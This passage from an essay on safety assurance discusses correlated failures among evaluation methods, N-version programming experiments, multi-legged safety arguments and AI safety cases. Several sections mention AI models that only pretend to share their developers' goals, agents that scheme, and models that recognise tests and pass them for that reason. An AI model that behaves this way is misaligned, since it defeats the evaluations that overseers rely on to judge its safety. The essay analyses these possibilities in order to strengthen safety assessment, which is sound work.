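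|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely everywhere | 20% | 20% | 0 | 2% |
| More likely where A is weak | 60% | 10% | 0.04 | 6% |
| Only where A is strong | 0% | 25% | −0.02 | 0% |

In the middle row, 60 faults in every 1,000 escape both methods instead of 20. Running A twice would do slightly better, because both runs would miss only 50. So using different methods is not always best when one is much stronger. Littlewood and colleagues prove that if two runs of A are as good as two runs of B, one run of each is at least as good as either pair.

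They illustrate this with an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. The results cover 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested it. From the share of students who missed each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what pairs of students would miss:

| Faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
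| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each, if misses were uncorrelated | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One of each, fault by fault | 19.9% | 17.9% |

Pairing a tester with a code reader worked best on both programs. On the second program, the pair did better than multiplying the two methods' average miss rates predicts, because the methods had different weaknesses. One fault was missed by 94% of testers but only 15% of code readers, while another was missed by 81% of code readers and 28% of testers. Each program had only eight faults, so the half-point difference on the first program means little.

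Safety assessors can do this calculation when they know which behaviours they have planted. On the two *AuditBench* behaviours in the previous section, deference to users and concern for animal welfare, the agent with only chat missed 40% on average and the agent with Petri transcripts missed 39%. Multiplying these averages gives a joint miss rate of about 15.6%, but multiplying the rates for each behaviour and then averaging gives 14.5%, so the covariance is slightly negative. Two runs of the chat agent would miss 27%. For an unknown system, nobody has a list of the failures, so the covariance is usually a guess. A positive covariance also makes overlap-based estimates of missed failures too low.

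### Twenty-seven programs with one job

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 use a related design, which compares the outputs of two programs and disconnects the controls if the outputs differ too much.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs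 with those of a trusted program.

Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight failed together on two tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a line. The shared faults all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may have been harder for everyone.

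They generalised cautiously because the experiment covered one problem, the longest program had 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little experience outside their degrees. They concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than independence would predict, but they did not rule out the method. A later review, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity*, finds clear evidence of some improvement over a single program but no agreement about how much.

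Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how people develop the programs would do little to prevent correlated failures. Giving several copies of one auditing model slightly different instructions looks like such a minor change. Correlated failures have become a practical question again for software too, because language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026).

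### Arguments with two legs

The covariance formula doesn't cover a proof and an evaluation, because they don't search for the same faults. Bloomfield and Littlewood instead ask how much each adds to a person's confidence in a single claim. They call each line of reasoning a leg, which consists of some evidence, the assumptions behind it and the claim it supports. The safety argument for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had two legs supporting a claim about the software in its main protection system.

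In their example, the claim is that some software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The testing leg assumes that the tests resemble real use. The proof leg shows that the program meets its specification, and assumes that the specification correctly describes what the engineers wanted. Suppose each assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and the tests leave a doubt of 10% even if they do resemble real use. To be cautious, count a leg as worthless if its assumption is false, and the claim as false if no leg remains. Then

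- doubt from testing alone = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19
- doubt from the proof alone = 0.1

Let r be the probability that both assumptions are false. With both legs, the claim can be false only if the proof's assumption is false. Either the testing leg has failed too, which has probability r, or it still stands and leaves a doubt of 10%:

- doubt from testing and proof = r + (0.1 − r) × 0.1

For two testing legs with different assumptions, the cautious view is that two sound legs are no better than one. The doubt is then r + (1 − r) × 0.1. These formulas give the following levels of confidence in the claim:

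| Chance that both assumptions are false | Two testing legs | Testing and proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% | 90% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 1% (they fail independently) | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 0% (they never fail together) | 90% | 99% |

In the top row, two testing legs give the same 81% as one, and adding testing to the proof leaves its 90% unchanged. In the other rows, a second leg helps because it may still hold when the first fails. The last column applies only to a proof that would establish the whole claim. It does not apply to the proof about the mail server, because the agent can leak in other ways.

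Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions would be independent in practice. Someone who discovers that the tests didn't resemble real use may reasonably suspect that the specification is wrong too. Bloomfield and Littlewood also mention a study of physicists, who for more than a century were overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements of constants such as the speed of light, even though colleagues around the world could check their work.

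A favourable second leg can even reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled the beliefs of an expert who combines testing with formal verification. The tests rely on an oracle, which decides whether each output is correct, much as a judge does in a safety assessment. In one example, the expert's confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000 changes as follows:

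| Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The expert is almost sure that the specification is correct, but thinks there is less than a 1% chance that the program is perfect. A flawed program would almost never pass verification against a correct specification, but the model assumes that any program would pass against a wrong one. A pass is therefore evidence that the specification is wrong, and adding it to the test results raises the probability of that from 0.04% to 3.7%. The expert also believes that a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, which would have reported no failures however bad the program was, so the successful verification makes the test results less trustworthy.

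Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of these beliefs look unrealistic. In a more ordinary example, either leg alone left 12% doubt, and both together left 4.5%. Still, the first example shows that adding one favourable result to another isn't always safe when both depend on related assumptions.

### What AI tools have in common

AI developers often use several layers of protection, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much the chance of this depends on the correlation between the layers' failures. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

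Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that could cause them to fail, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Three of the cheapest techniques are training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. By contrast, debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity, clearly share only one weakness. Both could fail if models generalise from their training in dangerous ways.

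Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. Two techniques with the same weakness may fail on different occasions, so a list of shared weaknesses doesn't give the covariance of their failures. Dung and Mai leave out safety evaluations, but the tools in a safety portfolio have their own shared weaknesses.

Tools that share a judge can miss the same failures. Suppose four tools each miss 20% of a system's failures. If their misses are independent, all four miss only 0.16%. But suppose they all use a judge that can't recognise 5% of the failures, perhaps because the harmful answers are written as computer code, and their other misses are independent. Each tool still misses 20%, but all four together miss about 5.1%, roughly 30 times as many. Adding more tools can't bring this below 5% unless one of them uses a judge that can recognise some of those failures. A fairly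 cheap way to check for a shared weakness is to rescore a sample of the responses with a different judge or have a person read them.

Automated attackers and auditing agents start from seed prompts, which are requests or instructions. Sharing these prompts across tools can have a similar effect, because every tool then misses whatever isn't on the list. The system never produces the harmful response during testing, so the assessor needs requests from a different source rather than a second judge.

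Models that recognise tests are a harder problem, because changing the judge or the prompts may make no difference. Suppose an assessor thinks a model has a 10% chance of recognising the tests and passing them all for that reason, and a 5% chance of passing them all if it doesn't recognise them. After a perfect score, the probability that the model recognised the tests is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. As with the suspicious verification, an unusually good result can be evidence that something is wrong with the test.

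A model's ability to recognise tests weakens some kinds of evidence more than others. A successful attack still demonstrates a failure, even if the model knew it was being tested, and a proof about every input in a region holds whether or not the model can tell which inputs are tests. Good results from behavioural evaluations are most at risk. Records of the model's behaviour in real use largely avoid this problem, but they are available only after release.

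### Numbers and structured arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptably low. It divides this main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them, so the different kinds of evidence don't need a common scale. The company with the email agent might argue that labelled files can't leave through the mail server, that the agent rarely leaks when nobody is attacking it, and that hardly any hostile emails reach it. The proof supports the first claim and the evaluation supports the second. The attack shows why the company also needs the third, for which it has no evidence yet.

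According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. But Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method. They say AI safety cases tend to argue after development that a system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step. Without a history of such decisions, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used merely to approve what the developer has already decided to do.

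A written argument can record a shared weakness even when nobody knows how to measure it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried out a safety case for an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. The case concerns scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own aims. One objection they list is that two claims rest on the same kind of proxy evaluation, which measures something easier to test in place of the real danger. The two claims are sufficient together only if they don't share a way of failing. Under their method, decision-makers must also state which simplifications they rely on and what they don't understand, though the researchers haven't yet tested how well the method measures a real person's understanding.

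The usual layout of a safety case can hide this kind of problem. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2026), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, object that a tree of claims doesn't show how one factor can undermine several branches. If two branches depend on the same judge, each may look well supported to a reader who checks them one at a time. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, complain that the main claim is often an unqualified statement that the risk is acceptable, when the evidence can't make this certain.

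Such objections are a reason to use numbers. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue in *Confidence* that a proper risk assessment needs a figure for confidence in its claims. Anyone who uses numbers has to state how strongly they think two assumptions are linked, which is easy to avoid in prose. Numbers also show how much the link matters. In the table for testing and proof, confidence ranges from 90% to 99% depending only on how often the two assumptions fail together.

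Trustworthy numbers to put into such a model are hard to find. Even Littlewood and Wright's deliberately simplified model, with six variables, needs twelve parameters to describe one expert's beliefs. They found its odd results by studying the formulas, and warn that someone who only entered numbers into a program might have accepted the output without noticing them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence when the required reliability is extremely high. Even at much lower levels, the data would be hard to get. If two tools each miss 1% of failures independently, an assessor would need about 10,000 known failures to expect a single joint miss.

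Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two approaches in Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking such arguments. Their *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) assesses confidence by logical soundness, probability, a deliberate search for objections, and the risks that remain. In their *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, the probability calculation depends on how independent and diverse the smaller claims are.

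For AI systems, the conclusion probably has to rest mainly on the structured argument, because there are few measurements of how often tools fail together. Rough numbers are still useful for deciding what to investigate next. If two legs of the argument depend on the same judge, and that dependence would lower confidence from 98% to 90%, checking the judge is probably more useful than running another attack that also relies on it.
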